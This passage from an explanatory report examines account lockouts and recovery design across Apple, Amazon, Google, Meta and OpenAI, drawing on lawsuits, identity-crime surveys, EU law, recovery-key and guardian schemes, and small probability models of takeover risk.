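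The limit on staff has to hold even when the agent is sure that the person asking is the owner. An owner who needs a document in their mailbox for surgery the next morning would have to wait like everyone else. If the provider allows exceptions for emergencies, impostors will claim to have emergencies, so exceptions would need strong proof of identity, such as a passport check at a branch, and not just an urgent story.

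Waiting is harder to justify at work. A company that locks an employee out for two days loses two days of work, and the help desk exists largely to prevent that. But a company knows its employees and can often see them in person, so it has evidence that an email provider lacks. It could require a manager's approval for an immediate reset and keep the wait for employees whom nobody can vouch for. It could also let the employee back into ordinary email at once but delay access to administrative systems. At Clorox, the first account would then have given the attacker less access, and the second, which belonged to someone in IT security, would have taken longer to get into.

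## What lockouts cost owners and when they become permanent

People use "lockout" to mean that an owner is partway through a waiting period, that the provider has refused the owner's claim for lack of proof, or that the provider has suspended the account. The sign-in page can look much the same in each case, but waiting helps only in the first.

In one forum member's experience, Apple's recovery waits have lasted from 3 to 27 days. A temporary lockout in April 2025 is better documented, although it did not involve a recovery request. *Locked Out of Apple Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2025) collects posts by the programmer Dave DeLong, who had heard of four developers losing access within a day. Two days later, everyone he had heard about had regained access with help from Apple's developer relations staff. None of the posts explained the cause.

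Waiting doesn't help an owner whose recovery claim has been refused. In December 2023, pickpockets in Scottsdale, Arizona, took the iPhone of Michael Mathews, a technology executive. He went straight to the police, but thieves had already got into the phone, according to Communications Litigation Today's *Apple User Sues After He Can't Access Account Following iPhone Theft* (2024). His complaint says they changed the account's recovery key and Apple won't reset it, although he can prove the account is his. In February 2025, his lawyers said he had been locked out for more than a year (Kutak Rock's *Partner Jon Breyer Represents Client in Suit Against Apple* (2025)).

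A provider may suspend an account without doubting the owner's identity. In December 2025, Paris Buttfield-Addison, an Australian author of books on Apple programming, tried to redeem a $500 Apple gift card. TidBITS's *Compromised Apple Gift Card Leads to Apple Account Lockout* (2025) reports that the card came from a well-known retailer. The code failed, and Apple soon locked the account he had held for about 25 years. Buttfield-Addison (2025) writes that support staff would not explain the decision and told him that escalating it would not change the outcome. Apple restored the account on December 18, and someone else appeared to have already redeemed the card. But Tsai (2025) quotes a report in which a senior Apple support adviser thought it very unlikely that the card alone had caused the lock.

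A hijacker can also cause a suspension. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (March 2024) is a letter to Meta from the attorneys general of 40 states and the District of Columbia about its users' complaints. In one complaint, a hacker ran inappropriate ads from someone's Facebook account, and Facebook suspended it. That owner has to prove ownership and get the suspension lifted.

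In *Full Details of My Google Account Issue*, a forum user says that Google approved an appeal against a disabled account and then a recovery request. The recovery link still led to a message about too many failed attempts, and waits of 48 hours, 72 hours and more than a week did not clear it. This is one person's unconfirmed report, but it suggests that a limit on failed attempts can block an owner even when the provider has approved their recovery request.

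### What owners lose while they wait

How much a delay harms an owner depends on what the account is for. Mathews says that his consulting firm had to shut down entirely without his files. Velazco's *Thieves took their iPhones. Apple won't give their digital lives back* also describes Robin Davis, a sales executive who lost her contacts, work data and wedding photos after a thief in New York took her phone. Eli Munk, an accountant, got many fraudulent charges reversed but never recovered years of photos or several hundred dollars from his betting accounts.

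The harm a lockout does over time depends on how the owner uses the account. Someone who needs an email address to earn a living loses money every day, as in the earlier cost model. Someone who mainly stores photos in the account may lose almost nothing during a two-week wait, but may lose everything if the lockout is permanent. When a provider doubts a claim to a photo archive, a longer wait may therefore do far less harm than a refusal.

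Buttfield-Addison had backups, but he still lost thousands of dollars' worth of software and media. He valued the affected devices at more than $30,000. His Mac and iPhone worked only partly, and he called his iPad and watch completely useless. Apple's representatives told him that the block covered only media and services, but his devices also signed him out of Apple's messaging service, and he could not sign back in.

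Losing access to one account can also lock its owner out of others. If the woman who lost her phone has her bank's codes sent to her email, she can't approve a payment until she gets back into her email, so a seven-day wait could also cost her a late fee on the rent.

A forgotten device that cancels an Apple recovery request can make the wait much longer. If a relative turns on an old tablet ten days into a 13-day wait, and the new wait is also 13 days, the owner will be locked out for at least 23 days. Turning off every device avoids this, but the owner then can't use the ones that still worked during the wait.

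Repeated short lockouts add up. The developer John Siracusa, whom Tsai quotes in a 2026 update, had to unlock an Apple developer account every five days on average for three months, or about 18 times. Server errors often interrupted the process, and Siracusa had to start again.

### When the way back requires being signed in

*Is there a way out of this Amazon account recovery black hole?* (Elliott, 2026) describes how Henry Dickson, an Amazon customer for more than 20 years, lost access to his account when an update disabled his iPad. He restored the iPad and reinstalled Amazon's app, but Amazon asked him to approve the sign-in through a notification in that same app, which he couldn't see until he had signed in. Amazon's page for uploading a driver's license also required him to sign in. A representative had him email his ID instead and confirmed receiving it, but he then received an automatic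 reply that the address did not accept mail.

In the notation used earlier, let X stand for access to the account, D for approval in the app and L for a copy of the license. The rules Dickson faced were

X ⇐ D, D ⇐ X and X ⇐ L ∧ X

Each rule required the very thing it was supposed to provide, so Dickson could not get into his Amazon account however hard he tried. He spoke to about a dozen representatives. Elliott, a consumer advocate, then contacted Amazon on his behalf while Dickson emailed an executive, and the company turned off his two-factor authentication and old password. He hit another obstacle when Amazon told him his phone number was already in use.

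A provider could find these loops before its customers do by adapting the method of Wang and colleagues, who wrote websites' rules as logic to find easy ways into accounts. The provider would list what an owner still has after losing a device, add whatever those credentials unlock, and repeat until the list stops growing. If X never appears on the list, the design of the provider's recovery system locks that owner out.

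Amazon could remove the loop by dropping the sign-in requirement from its upload page, but then a license alone would be enough to recover an account (X ⇐ L), and anyone with a copy of Dickson's license could take his. Amazon could instead let the license start a waiting period, and send warnings to his email address and phone.

OpenAI customers have described a similar loop. In *Locked out by broken TOTP, no recovery code offered, no working fallback*, a paying user says that an authenticator app never produced codes. The user was still signed in on other devices, but turning off the second factor, adding a passkey or creating a recovery code all required a code from the broken authenticator. Resetting the password by email worked but signed the user out everywhere. Support eventually suggested opening a new account, which would have meant losing the chat history.

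Buttfield-Addison faced the same kind of demand when Apple suspended his account. The company wanted him to send documents through its secure file transfer system, which required a working Apple account.

### How many owners never get back in

The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2022 Consumer Impact Report* gives the most direct figure on permanent lockout. The center, a US nonprofit that advises victims of identity crime, surveyed 97 people who had contacted it after someone took over their social media account in 2021. Of these, 70% said they had been permanently locked out, 67% said posts had kept appearing on the account afterward, and about half had lost sales revenue. Instagram accounts were involved in 85% of cases and Facebook accounts in 25%, so some cases involved both.

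The share of all takeover victims who permanently lose their accounts is likely to be lower than among these 97, perhaps much lower. All 97 had asked a charity for help, and someone who gets an account back within an hour has little reason to do that. "Permanently" was also the victims' own description, and some may have got back in later. Even if the 97 were a random sample, the true share would probably lie anywhere between 61% and 79%.

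Small businesses reported similar trouble in the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2022 Business Impact Report*. Half of the owners and executives who responded had lost control of a social media account, and nearly 90% of those lost revenue as a result. Businesses that had suffered an attack may have been more willing to respond.

Newer surveys measure how common takeovers are more than how they end. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Consumer Impact Report* (2025) found that 35.3% of identity crime victims among the general consumers it surveyed reported a social media takeover, up from 29.4% a year earlier. The center also emailed the survey to victims who had asked it for help, but only 4% completed it.

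The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2026 Trends in Identity Report* (2026) covers 6,188 people who contacted the center between April 2025 and March 2026. They reported 2,512 account takeovers. In about 500 of these, the victim found out because they could no longer sign in, and two-thirds of those cases involved email or social media accounts. Owners who find out this way have already missed the easiest chance to object.

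A smaller survey of 147 victims asked whether their problem had been resolved. Of those with no continuing financial harm, 53% said yes, compared with 9% of those with any such harm (about 7 of 81 people). Nobody with three or more kinds of financial harm reported a resolution. These figures cover every kind of identity crime, including fake loans and tax fraud, so they can't be used as recovery rates for accounts. Financial harm could make cases harder to resolve, or unresolved cases could lead to more harm because they have more time to cause debt.

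Complaints to state governments about account takeovers on Meta's platforms rose steeply. The attorneys general told Meta that New York received 73 complaints in 2019 and 783 in 2023. It received 128 in January 2024 alone, a pace of about 1,500 a year. From 2022 to 2023, complaints rose by 740% in Vermont, 330% in North Carolina, 270% in Pennsylvania and 256% in Illinois.

Most people who lose an Instagram account probably never write to an attorney general, so these counts are far below the number of takeovers. The counts may also have risen because more people learned that they could complain this way. The letter suggests a possible link with Meta's layoffs of November 2022 but says this is uncertain. It also asks Meta for the number of takeovers over the previous five years. Such figures, along with the share of refused claimants who later turned out to be owners, would be much better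 evidence than any survey of people seeking help.

### Who is hit hardest

In the 2026 data, the problem also differs between groups. The percentages describe the cases each group brought to the center, not how likely its members are to become victims.

| Group | What stands out in their cases | Everyone who contacted the center |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors of domestic violence (139 people) | Someone got into a phone or computer in 53% of compromises | 27% |
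| People who are homeless (53 people) | Theft of physical items in 53% of compromises | 16% |
| Households with incomes below $20,000 | Theft of physical items in 26% of compromises | 16% |
| People aged 65 and older | Account takeover in 70% of misuse cases | 50% |

An abusive partner can defeat most of the evidence that recovery relies on. Among survivors who identified the thief, 54% named a former spouse or partner and 10% a current one. The center points out that ex-partners know passwords and the answers to security questions. They may also have a tablet that is still signed in, and using it could cancel the survivor's Apple recovery request. Because a familiar home address counts as evidence of ownership, an abuser can look more like the owner than a survivor who has fled to a shelter does.

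Someone who is homeless may lose a phone and identity documents in the same theft, leaving them unable to receive a code or show a support agent any identification. Waiting is also hard, because the provider may send its final instructions to a phone number they can't keep active for two weeks.

Account takeovers made up 39% of misuse cases reported by people with household incomes below $20,000, compared with 51% for those earning over $100,000. But the lower-income group was more likely to have several incidents to deal with at once. Only 30% of people gave their income, so these differences are uncertain. Larger bank balances may partly explain the high share of takeovers among older people, as the center suggests, but that share doesn't show that older people have more trouble getting accounts back.

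There is less evidence about people who often lose their phone numbers, but someone who can't pay for a prepaid plan may lose the number that receives their recovery codes. People with stable numbers are at risk too, since takeovers of accounts with phone companies rose from 3.9% to 6.8% of all takeovers within the year. A person in prison may be unable to see a warning or answer it before the deadline.

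### When a lockout becomes permanent

A lockout can be permanent because nobody can undo it, because the provider won't, or because the owner can't find anyone to ask. If an owner or a thief has turned on Apple's Advanced Data Protection, Apple can't read most of the stored data, so no appeal could recover it. Mathews did not use this feature. Velazco reports that Apple may hold the keys to data stored without it, and Mathews's lawyer said that Apple had never claimed to be unable to return the data.

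Apple warns that an owner without the recovery key can be "locked out" of the account "permanently". The rule protects owners who chose the key themselves, but a thief who had seen the phone's passcode could create a key or replace the existing one. Apple then enforced the rule against the owner, as if the owner had chosen the key. In January 2024, Apple released Stolen Device Protection, which requires a face or fingerprint scan for some actions and delays changes to the account password. It was off by default when Velazco wrote.

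The table lists the routes that owners found after the normal process failed, and how each case turned out.

| Provider and problem | Route the owner found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: a thief changed the recovery key | None, so Mathews sued | Still locked out after more than a year |
| Apple: suspension | Support, then Executive Relations | Restored within days of wide publicity |
| Amazon: approval needed on a disabled device | ID upload, phone support, then an executive | Restored |
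| Google: disabled account | Online appeal and account recovery | Both approved, but sign-in still blocked |
| Microsoft: hijacked account | Recovery form, twice a day | Back in after a week, with old security details still attached |
| Meta: hijacked and disabled accounts | Online forms, some requiring ID | No reply, according to several complaints |
| OpenAI: broken authenticator | Support tickets | Advice to open a new account |

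Apple and Amazon both reversed outcomes that their support staff had treated as final or could not change. An Apple executive team called Buttfield-Addison after several technology sites covered his story, and Dickson had a consumer advocate's help. Owners without an audience or a contact may have equally good evidence but never reach anyone who can act on it.

Some owners have sued. Mathews filed in federal court in San Jose, California, in January 2024, asking for his data and at least $5 million. A second Apple user, Yang, sued within about two months. According to Communications Litigation Today's *Apple User Sues to Recover AppleID Access After His Account Was Hacked* (2024), Yang argued that Apple was leaving thieves with full access to his accounts and photos of his children. Mathews's lawyer told Velazco that the firm had taken on 10 more clients with similar complaints, and that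 the Mathews case was entering discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

In June 2025, a federal judge in San Jose refused to dismiss an Apple user's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress over the recovery key process (Mealey's, *Emotional Distress Claim Over Hacked Apple Account Again Survives Dismissal*, 2025). The ruling means the claim would be valid if the user proved the facts. It doesn't decide whether Apple did anything wrong or require it to return anyone's account.

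### What European law covers

Under Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after it removes their content or suspends their account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, so the platform can't leave them entirely to software.

A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. This is free or nearly free for the user, and the body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. The user can still go to court.

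These rights apply only when the platform makes a decision about content or terms, so a hijacker changing the password does not trigger them. The table gives one interpretation of how the wording applies to different lockouts.

| What happened | Do Articles 20 and 21 apply? |
|---|---|
| The platform suspended an account over the owner's posts | Yes |
| The platform suspended it over a hijacker's posts | Probably, if the owner can show that the account is theirs |
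| A hijacker changed the password | No |
| The platform refused a recovery claim for lack of proof | Probably not, because the dispute is about identity |
| An email or private storage provider locked the account | Generally no, because the service doesn't spread content to the public |

One person told the attorneys general that a hijacker was posting under their name, and that Facebook had found no violation when friends reported the account as fake. In the EU, someone who reports illegal content can challenge a platform's refusal to remove it. An owner who can't get back into their account might therefore still force the platform to take down the hijacker's posts, or even the whole account.

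Article 12 also covers email and storage companies, which must give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. This entitles a locked-out owner to communicate with the provider, but not to any particular answer. EU data protection law also lets people request a copy of their personal data, and the OpenAI user tried this. But if the provider reasonably doubts who is asking, it can ask for more proof of identity, which the owner may be unable to give.

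### The case against a human appeal

Providers have a serious reason to refuse appeals. If they let owners appeal with weak evidence, impostors will appeal too, and reviewers may be no better at telling them apart than Meta was after the Instagram resets.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 800,000 locked-out owners of accounts on a large service appeal each year. Suppose also that reviewers spend half an hour on each case, accept 90% of owners and wrongly accept 5% of impostors.

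| | 200,000 fraudulent appeals | 2 million fraudulent appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who get back in | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Takeovers | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Owners helped for each takeover | 72 | about 7 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | about 280 | about 780 |

A company with a billion users could afford either number of reviewers, so scale alone is a weak excuse. The risk of takeovers is a better one, because impostors can file appeals in bulk once they learn that some succeed, whereas the number of honest owners hardly changes. An appeal would therefore have to require much more of an impostor than filling out a form.

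Services that check identity in person show that this is possible. Saxe's bank asks customers to bring a passport or driver's license to a branch, so an impostor would have to show their face and risk arrest. Banks can also sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, as Munk found, whereas an email provider can't undo showing someone's private photos to an impostor.

Uploaded documents are weaker evidence, because someone other than the owner may have a picture of the owner's license. Driver's licenses and state IDs were the items people most often reported stolen to the Identity Theft Resource Center in 2025 and 2026. Among job scam victims, 46% had given the scammer their license details. Even accounts with identity-checking services such as ID.me were among those most often taken over after these scams, although the center traced only eight such victims.

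Checking a passport also works only if the provider knows the account owner's real name, and an email provider may have only whatever name the user typed. Apple often has more evidence, such as payment cards and device receipts. Lorrie Cranor, who directs a security institute at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested to Velazco that Apple could require police reports for stolen phones. A thief would have to lie to the police to get one.

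Apple also has shops where staff could compare a face with a passport. One support representative told Buttfield-Addison that he could plead his case at the company's Sydney headquarters, but most owners could not rely on doing that. A formal procedure could require both a visit and a waiting period, in case the documents were forged. It would have helped Mathews only if Apple had given his passport and receipts more weight than a recovery key that a thief had set.

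In-person checks would still leave out people who live far from a shop or have had their documents stolen. Homeless people and survivors who left home without their papers would be among the most likely to fail. Providers could let owners register an identity document in advance, though owners would give up some privacy, or accept confirmation from a caseworker or other guardian the owner had already named.

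## Giving up the provider's help for keys only the user holds

An account owner can also decide in advance that the provider should never restore access because of a story, a document or a text message. The owner keeps one or more secret keys, and the provider agrees not to let anyone in by easier routes. Support staff then have no power to give the account to an impostor, but they can't restore the owner's access either, so an owner who loses the keys may never get back in.

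In the notation used earlier, a provider that accepts a convincing call to the help desk (H), an emailed link (E) or a recovery key (K) follows the rules

X ⇐ H, X ⇐ E and X ⇐ K

Opting out deletes the first two. Each deleted rule removes one way in for an impostor and one way back for the owner.

### How far Apple, Google and OpenAI go

Apple's recovery key is a 28-character code that an owner creates on a signed-in iPhone, iPad or Mac. Setting one up turns off the standard recovery process, including its waiting period. Even if every character were a digit, there would be 10 billion billion billion possible keys, far too many to guess. Apple can't supply a copy, so an owner who loses the key can be locked out permanently.

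An owner who has forgotten the password must enter both the recovery key and a code that Apple sends to the trusted phone number, so a burglar who finds the printed key can't use it without receiving the owner's texts. But the key would not help the woman who lost her phone after changing her number, because Apple would send the code to her old number. An owner who chooses a recovery key also has to keep the phone number up to date.

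Apple recommends printing the key or writing it down, and suggests keeping copies in more than one place, perhaps with a trusted relative. It warns against saving the key in its own password, photo or notes apps, because an owner who is locked out can't open them. An owner can later use a signed-in device to remove the key, which turns standard recovery back on.

Google's Advanced Protection Program is a free service for people whom attackers may target, such as journalists, activists and campaign staff. Members need a passkey or a security key to sign in on a new device. Google now recommends that they add a recovery phone number, a recovery email address and a spare key. According to Google's *Passkeys are now available for high risk users*, when the program opened to passkeys, Google required people to add recovery options as they enrolled, such as a phone number and email address or another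 key.

Members of Google's Advanced Protection give up less of the provider's help than people who use Apple's recovery key. Google's *Common questions with Advanced Protection Program* explains that someone who has lost their keys and is not signed in anywhere can still submit a recovery request. Google takes a few days to verify the person's identity, then emails the recovery address to say when they can sign in. The owner has to turn Advanced Protection on again afterward. Google mentions extra identity checks but doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't tell how hard they would be for an impostor to pass.

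An iPhone backup can also bypass Google's protection. If a member backs up the phone to Apple's iCloud, anyone who restores that backup to a new device will be signed in to the member's Google account. Google therefore advises members to protect their iCloud accounts with security keys.

OpenAI introduced Advanced Account Security on April 30, 2026, for ChatGPT accounts and its coding tool, Codex. The setting turns off passwords, texted and emailed sign-in codes, and recovery by email or text. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) explains that it does so because an attacker who has taken over someone's mailbox or phone number could use that access to get into their ChatGPT account.

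To enroll, a user needs at least two passkeys or security keys, one of which must work across devices, and must save a set of recovery keys. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, each recovery key works only once, and OpenAI unlocks the account 48 hours after someone enters a valid one. Support staff can explain the options but can't reset a password, remove the setting or add a new way to sign in.

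| | Apple recovery key | Google Advanced Protection | OpenAI Advanced Account Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner gives up | Standard account recovery | Easier recovery checks | Email and text recovery, and resets by support staff |
| What restores access | The key and a code sent to the trusted number | A spare key, or a recovery request | A spare passkey or security key, or a recovery key |
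| Waiting period | None stated | A few days for a recovery request | 48 hours after a valid recovery key |
| If the owner loses every key | Permanent lockout if they can't sign in | They can still request recovery | They may lose the account |

### Why a correct key may still need a wait

A correct key doesn't prove that the person using it owns the account. A visitor may have photographed the printed key, or malware may have copied it from a file on the owner's computer. If the key works immediately, an impostor can get into the account before the owner knows that anyone else has the key. A 48-hour wait gives the owner time to respond.

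The table compares the two designs on the assumption that a recovery key is enough by itself, as it is at OpenAI, and that an owner who can still sign in can stop a pending recovery.

| State of the recovery key | If it works at once | If it works after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: only the owner has it | The owner gets in immediately | The owner gets in two days later |
| Lost: nobody has it | The owner needs a passkey to get in | The owner needs a passkey to get in |
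| Leaked: both have it | The impostor can get in immediately | An owner with a passkey has two days to stop the impostor |
| Stolen: only the impostor has it | The impostor can get in immediately | An owner with a passkey has two days to stop the impostor |

The wait therefore protects owners who still have another way to sign in. Many victims of a copied key will have one, since someone who photographs a key written on paper in a desk drawer usually doesn't take the owner's phone. The wait doesn't protect an owner who has lost every passkey, and if no one else has made a claim, it only delays their recovery by two days.

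The owner also has to find out about the claim. OpenAI emails owners about new logins, but its instructions don't mention a warning when someone enters a recovery key or a button to cancel the recovery. OpenAI tells owners to replace their keys if they think someone else has them, which makes the old ones invalid. It doesn't say whether this stops a recovery that has already begun. If replacing the keys doesn't stop the recovery, or if no warning goes out, the 48-hour wait will prevent far fewer takeovers.

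Using the invented numbers from the earlier cost model, a 48-hour wait is worth its cost if more than about 3.8% of the people who enter a correct key are impostors. If a takeover would cost $50,000 instead of $5,000, as it might for a journalist with confidential sources, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. An ordinary user with an unremarkable chat history might reasonably prefer a key that works immediately.

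A thief with the owner's signed-in laptop could use the same design to lock the owner out. OpenAI lets people replace their recovery keys in the account settings, so the thief might be able to invalidate the owner's printed keys. OpenAI shortens sign-in sessions under the new setting, which gives the thief less time to do this.

### The argument for opting out

The case for giving up the provider's help rests on three premises: that someone is likely to attack the account through its recovery process, that the owner has spare keys, and that the owner stores them apart. Let a be the yearly chance of a takeover through the provider's recovery process, and V the harm it would do. Let b be the yearly chance of a permanent lockout that the provider could have prevented, and W the harm from that. Opting out is worthwhile if

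aV > bW

For most people, a is small. Google's older figures implied about 1 manual hijacking per 300 accounts a year, and most of those hijackers probably didn't need recovery. If a takeover and a permanent lockout are equally bad, an ordinary owner would have to be very confident of keeping the keys safe to justify giving up the provider's help. A dissident targeted by government spying may face a far higher chance of attack and much worse consequences.

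But being a target is not always a reason to opt out. Someone whose attacker is an abusive partner may be worse off with a printed key, because the partner can photograph it or throw it away. The owner would then have no support staff to turn to. Much of the benefit of these programs comes from passkeys and security keys, which don't work on fake sign-in pages. An owner can use these and still keep a slow recovery process, as members of Google's program do.

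Spare keys make permanent lockout less likely, but each copy gives an impostor another key to find. At the 5% rates of loss and leakage in the earlier example, a second copy cuts the chance of losing every key from 5% to 0.25%, but raises the chance of at least one leaking from 5% to 9.75%. A waiting period makes the second copy less risky, because an impostor who finds it can't use it immediately. Apple's requirement for a texted code has a similar effect.

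Owners may also have fewer working spares than they think. People don't use recovery keys day to day, so a missing one can go unnoticed for years. Creating a new set of OpenAI recovery keys invalidates the old set, but the old sheet may look just like the current one.

Storing the copies apart matters because a single fire or burglary can take both if they are in the same house. If the chance of that is 1%, the chance of losing both copies rises from 0.25% to about 1.25%. A copy in another city avoids this risk but may be hard to reach when the owner needs it. People who are homeless, or who have just left a violent home, may not have even one safe place to keep a key.

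Since June 1, 2026, OpenAI has required the setting for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives vetted security specialists its most capable and permissive models for cybersecurity work. Organizations can instead confirm that their own sign-in system resists phishing. A hijacker of one of these accounts could use the models to attack other people, so the harm could extend beyond the account's owner.

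### Adding passwords that are easy to forget

Someone who relies only on their own keys can make a lockout less likely without buying more hardware. One way is to add easily forgotten passwords, which Mouallem and Eyal recommend for cryptocurrency wallets, such as a long password that the owner memorizes but never writes down. A thief is unlikely to guess such a password, though the owner may well forget it.

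Their rule gives access to anyone who has either

- any one of the easily lost passwords, or
- more than half of the regular keys.

In a wallet with two regular keys, more than half means both. Mouallem and Eyal assume that each regular key has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of having leaked, and that each memorized password has a 30% chance of being lost but never leaks.

Without any passwords, the owner fails if at least one key is lost, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. An impostor gets in only if both keys have leaked, which has a probability of 0.01² = 0.01%. The total is 2%. With k memorized passwords, the owner is locked out only if they have also forgotten every one of them, so the chance of failure becomes

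0.3ᵏ × 1.99% + 0.01%

| Memorized passwords | Owner cannot get in | Impostor can get in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 0.01% | 2.00% |
| One | 0.60% | 0.01% | 0.61% |
| Two | 0.18% | 0.01% | 0.19% |
| Three | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.06% |

Two forgettable passwords cut the chance of failure by about a factor of ten. Mouallem and Eyal put the chance of failure with two passwords at 0.6%, but the rates they list give that figure with only one.

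How much memorized passwords help depends on the number of regular keys. With three keys, any two of which are enough, adding two passwords only cuts the chance of failure from about 0.06% to 0.03%, because half of the original risk was that two keys would leak, which extra passwords don't prevent. With four regular keys, three of which are needed, adding the passwords lowers the chance of failure to about 0.006%.

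The assumption that the passwords never leak is crucial, because any one of them opens the wallet. If each had a 1% chance of leaking, the wallet with two keys and two passwords would fail about 2.2% of the time, slightly more often than with no passwords. An owner who typed one into a fake website would lose everything. This is a serious problem for online accounts because phishing is common, and OpenAI has turned off passwords to prevent it. A provider could reduce the danger by making a memorized password start a waiting period instead of opening the account at once.

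The opposite rule applies to credentials that leak easily, such as the answers to security questions. Mouallem and Eyal found that the best design requires all the answers as well as at least half the regular keys. They also found that two such answers cut the chance of failure by about a factor of ten, but they assumed that owners never forget the answers. In Google's data, 21% of owners failed to give their city of birth correctly.

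### When a thief turns on the key

A recovery key protects the owner only if the owner set it. If a thief replaces the key, as Mathews says happened to him, even a carefully stored printed copy of the old key no longer works.

Mathews's lawsuit has tested whether Apple may refuse to help in that situation. In December 2024, Judge Jon Tigar let five of Mathews's claims go ahead, in an order published as FindLaw's *Matthews v. Apple, Inc*. At that stage, the judge had to assume the facts in the complaint were true. Apple argued that the thieves had caused the harm. Tigar replied that their crime came before Apple refused to return the data, so it did not come between the refusal and the harm Mathews blamed on it.

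Tigar also found that knowingly withholding someone's data could count as conversion, the legal term for wrongfully taking or keeping another person's property. This reasoning depends on Apple still having the data. Kutak Rock (2025), the law firm representing Mathews, says Apple's servers hold 2 terabytes of data. The other surviving claims were trespass, civil theft, unjust enrichment and unfair business practices.

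Mathews did less well when he objected to the feature itself. Tigar dismissed the privacy claim because Mathews had put the data in iCloud himself, and the recovery key had at most increased the risk that someone would steal it. Tigar also dismissed an emotional distress claim for lack of detail, but allowed Mathews to amend both claims. The June 2025 ruling on emotional distress that Mealey's reported was probably in the same case. Apple's terms of service may still matter. Apple argued that they excluded liability for data lost through other people's actions, but Tigar declined to consider them at that stage because Mathews disputed their authenticity.

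Ordinary recovery can fail against the same kind of thief. In the second lawsuit, David Yang says thieves took his iPhone in New York in February 2024 and changed his password and trusted phone number before he got back to his hotel. He filed an account recovery request after returning to Los Angeles, but the thieves canceled it, according to Communications Litigation Today. He also says they took or spent more than $14,000. He asked for $1 in damages, legal fees, and a chance to prove his identity and regain control of the account.

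A provider could make a recovery key harder to misuse by requiring the old key before anyone can replace it. Apple may already ask for the key when someone adds a trusted phone number. An owner who had lost the old key but was still signed in could replace it after a wait. The provider could also wait a week before a first recovery key takes effect, and leave standard recovery on until then. But a delay alone might not have saved Mathews, because thieves who still had his phone could have canceled his recovery request, as thieves did with Yang's.

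Advanced Account Security may carry a similar risk. OpenAI lists no waiting period in the enrollment steps, and it signs the account out on every device after setup. An intruder who got into an ordinary ChatGPT account might therefore be able to enroll it with their own passkeys and save the recovery keys. The owner could then no longer recover the account by email, and support staff could not remove the setting.

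## Recovery through trusted people and time-locked wallets

Owners who don't want to rely on a provider's judgment, or on finding a printed key years later, can use social recovery. They choose people they know as guardians in advance, and the guardians later vouch that a claimant is the owner. For example, the woman who lost her phone after changing her number could call her sister from a borrowed phone, and her sister would recognize her voice, which a help desk agent couldn't do.

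### Recovery contacts at Apple and Google

An Apple customer can name up to five guardians, whom Apple calls recovery contacts. A claimant verifies some information, then reaches one of these contacts in person or by phone. The contact's device produces a six-digit code, which the claimant enters to reset the password. The contact never gets access to the account.

A contact can also help recover data that Apple can't read. According to Apple's *Account recovery contact security*, the owner's device creates a key, K, that protects the data, then encrypts K with a second, random key, A. The contact's device stores the encrypted copy of K and Apple stores A, so neither the contact nor Apple can get at the data alone.

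During recovery, the code sets up an encrypted connection between the two people's devices. The contact's device sends the locked box and a secret that Apple issued when the owner set up the contact. The claimant's device presents that secret to Apple, which releases A and allows the password reset. The device can then unlock K and read the data.

Apple sees only an anonymous ID for each recovery contact until that person starts helping with a recovery, and it doesn't keep the contact's details afterward. So an intruder at Apple couldn't look up whom to trick, but Apple also can't remind owners whom they chose.

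If the account is in active use, the claimant must also know a recent device passcode or an older iCloud security code. Using a signed-in device would cancel a standard Apple recovery, but here it appears only to add this requirement. The owner probably knows the passcode, but a contact who has turned against the owner may not.

Google's *Recovery Contacts* describes a similar feature, meant to help people who have lost a phone or never updated their recovery number. An owner can name up to 10 contacts. The claimant gets a number from the recovery page and passes it to a contact, who must pick it out of three numbers within 15 minutes. If the number expires, the claimant can get another.

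Google sometimes requires more proof than the contact's approval. In that case, it imposes a security hold, which gives the owner a chance to stop a recovery that a careless or dishonest contact has approved. Members of Google's Advanced Protection Program can't have recovery contacts, but they can be contacts for other people.

### Testing whether friends can be fooled

Much of the evidence on guardians comes from *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know* (Schechter, Egelman and Reeder, 2009). The researchers built a recovery system for Microsoft accounts that required codes from three of an owner's four guardians. To get a code, each guardian had to say why they wanted it and type their name under a pledge about who they would give it to.

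In the first experiment, the researchers invited 43 Hotmail users to collect codes from guardians they had named several months earlier. Nineteen made the effort to contact them, and 17 of those (89%) got all three codes. Eight finished in under 100 minutes and 12 in under a day. The success rate was 57% among all 30 people who opened the instructions, but someone locked out of their email would probably try harder than someone competing for a gift card.

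Forgetting was a bigger problem, since 13 of the 18 people who got at least two codes had to look up who their guardians were. Apple offers no such list to customers who forget whom they chose.

The second experiment simulated impostors emailing guardians. Fifteen participants opened new email accounts in their own names, as an impostor could, and sent a generic plea for help to people they might choose as guardians. Of the 89 people the researchers counted, 4 gave away a code or the means to get one, 52 contacted the participant some other way, and 33 did not respond.

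An impostor has to collect enough codes before any guardian alerts the owner, who can then stop the recovery. Let c be the chance that a guardian gives away a code and d the chance that they ignore the message. With four guardians, the impostor's chance of success is

c²(1 + 2d + 3d²) if two codes are enough, and

c³(1 + 3d) if three are required.

With c = 4/89 and d = 33/89, these come to about 0.44% and 0.019%. (Schechter and colleagues give 0.46% for the first.) If no guardian alerted the owner, an impostor who needed two codes would succeed about 1.1% of the time, so the alerts stop more than half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A worried call from a friend may also be harder to ignore than an automated security email.

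Phone calls from people close to the owner succeeded much more often. Nine pairs of participants, nearly all of them couples, relatives or friends of at least five years, tried to get codes from each other's guardians. They succeeded with 19 of the 42 guardians they reached (45%). If each guardian gave in independently at that rate, a caller would get at least three of four codes about 24% of the time, and at least two of four about 61%.

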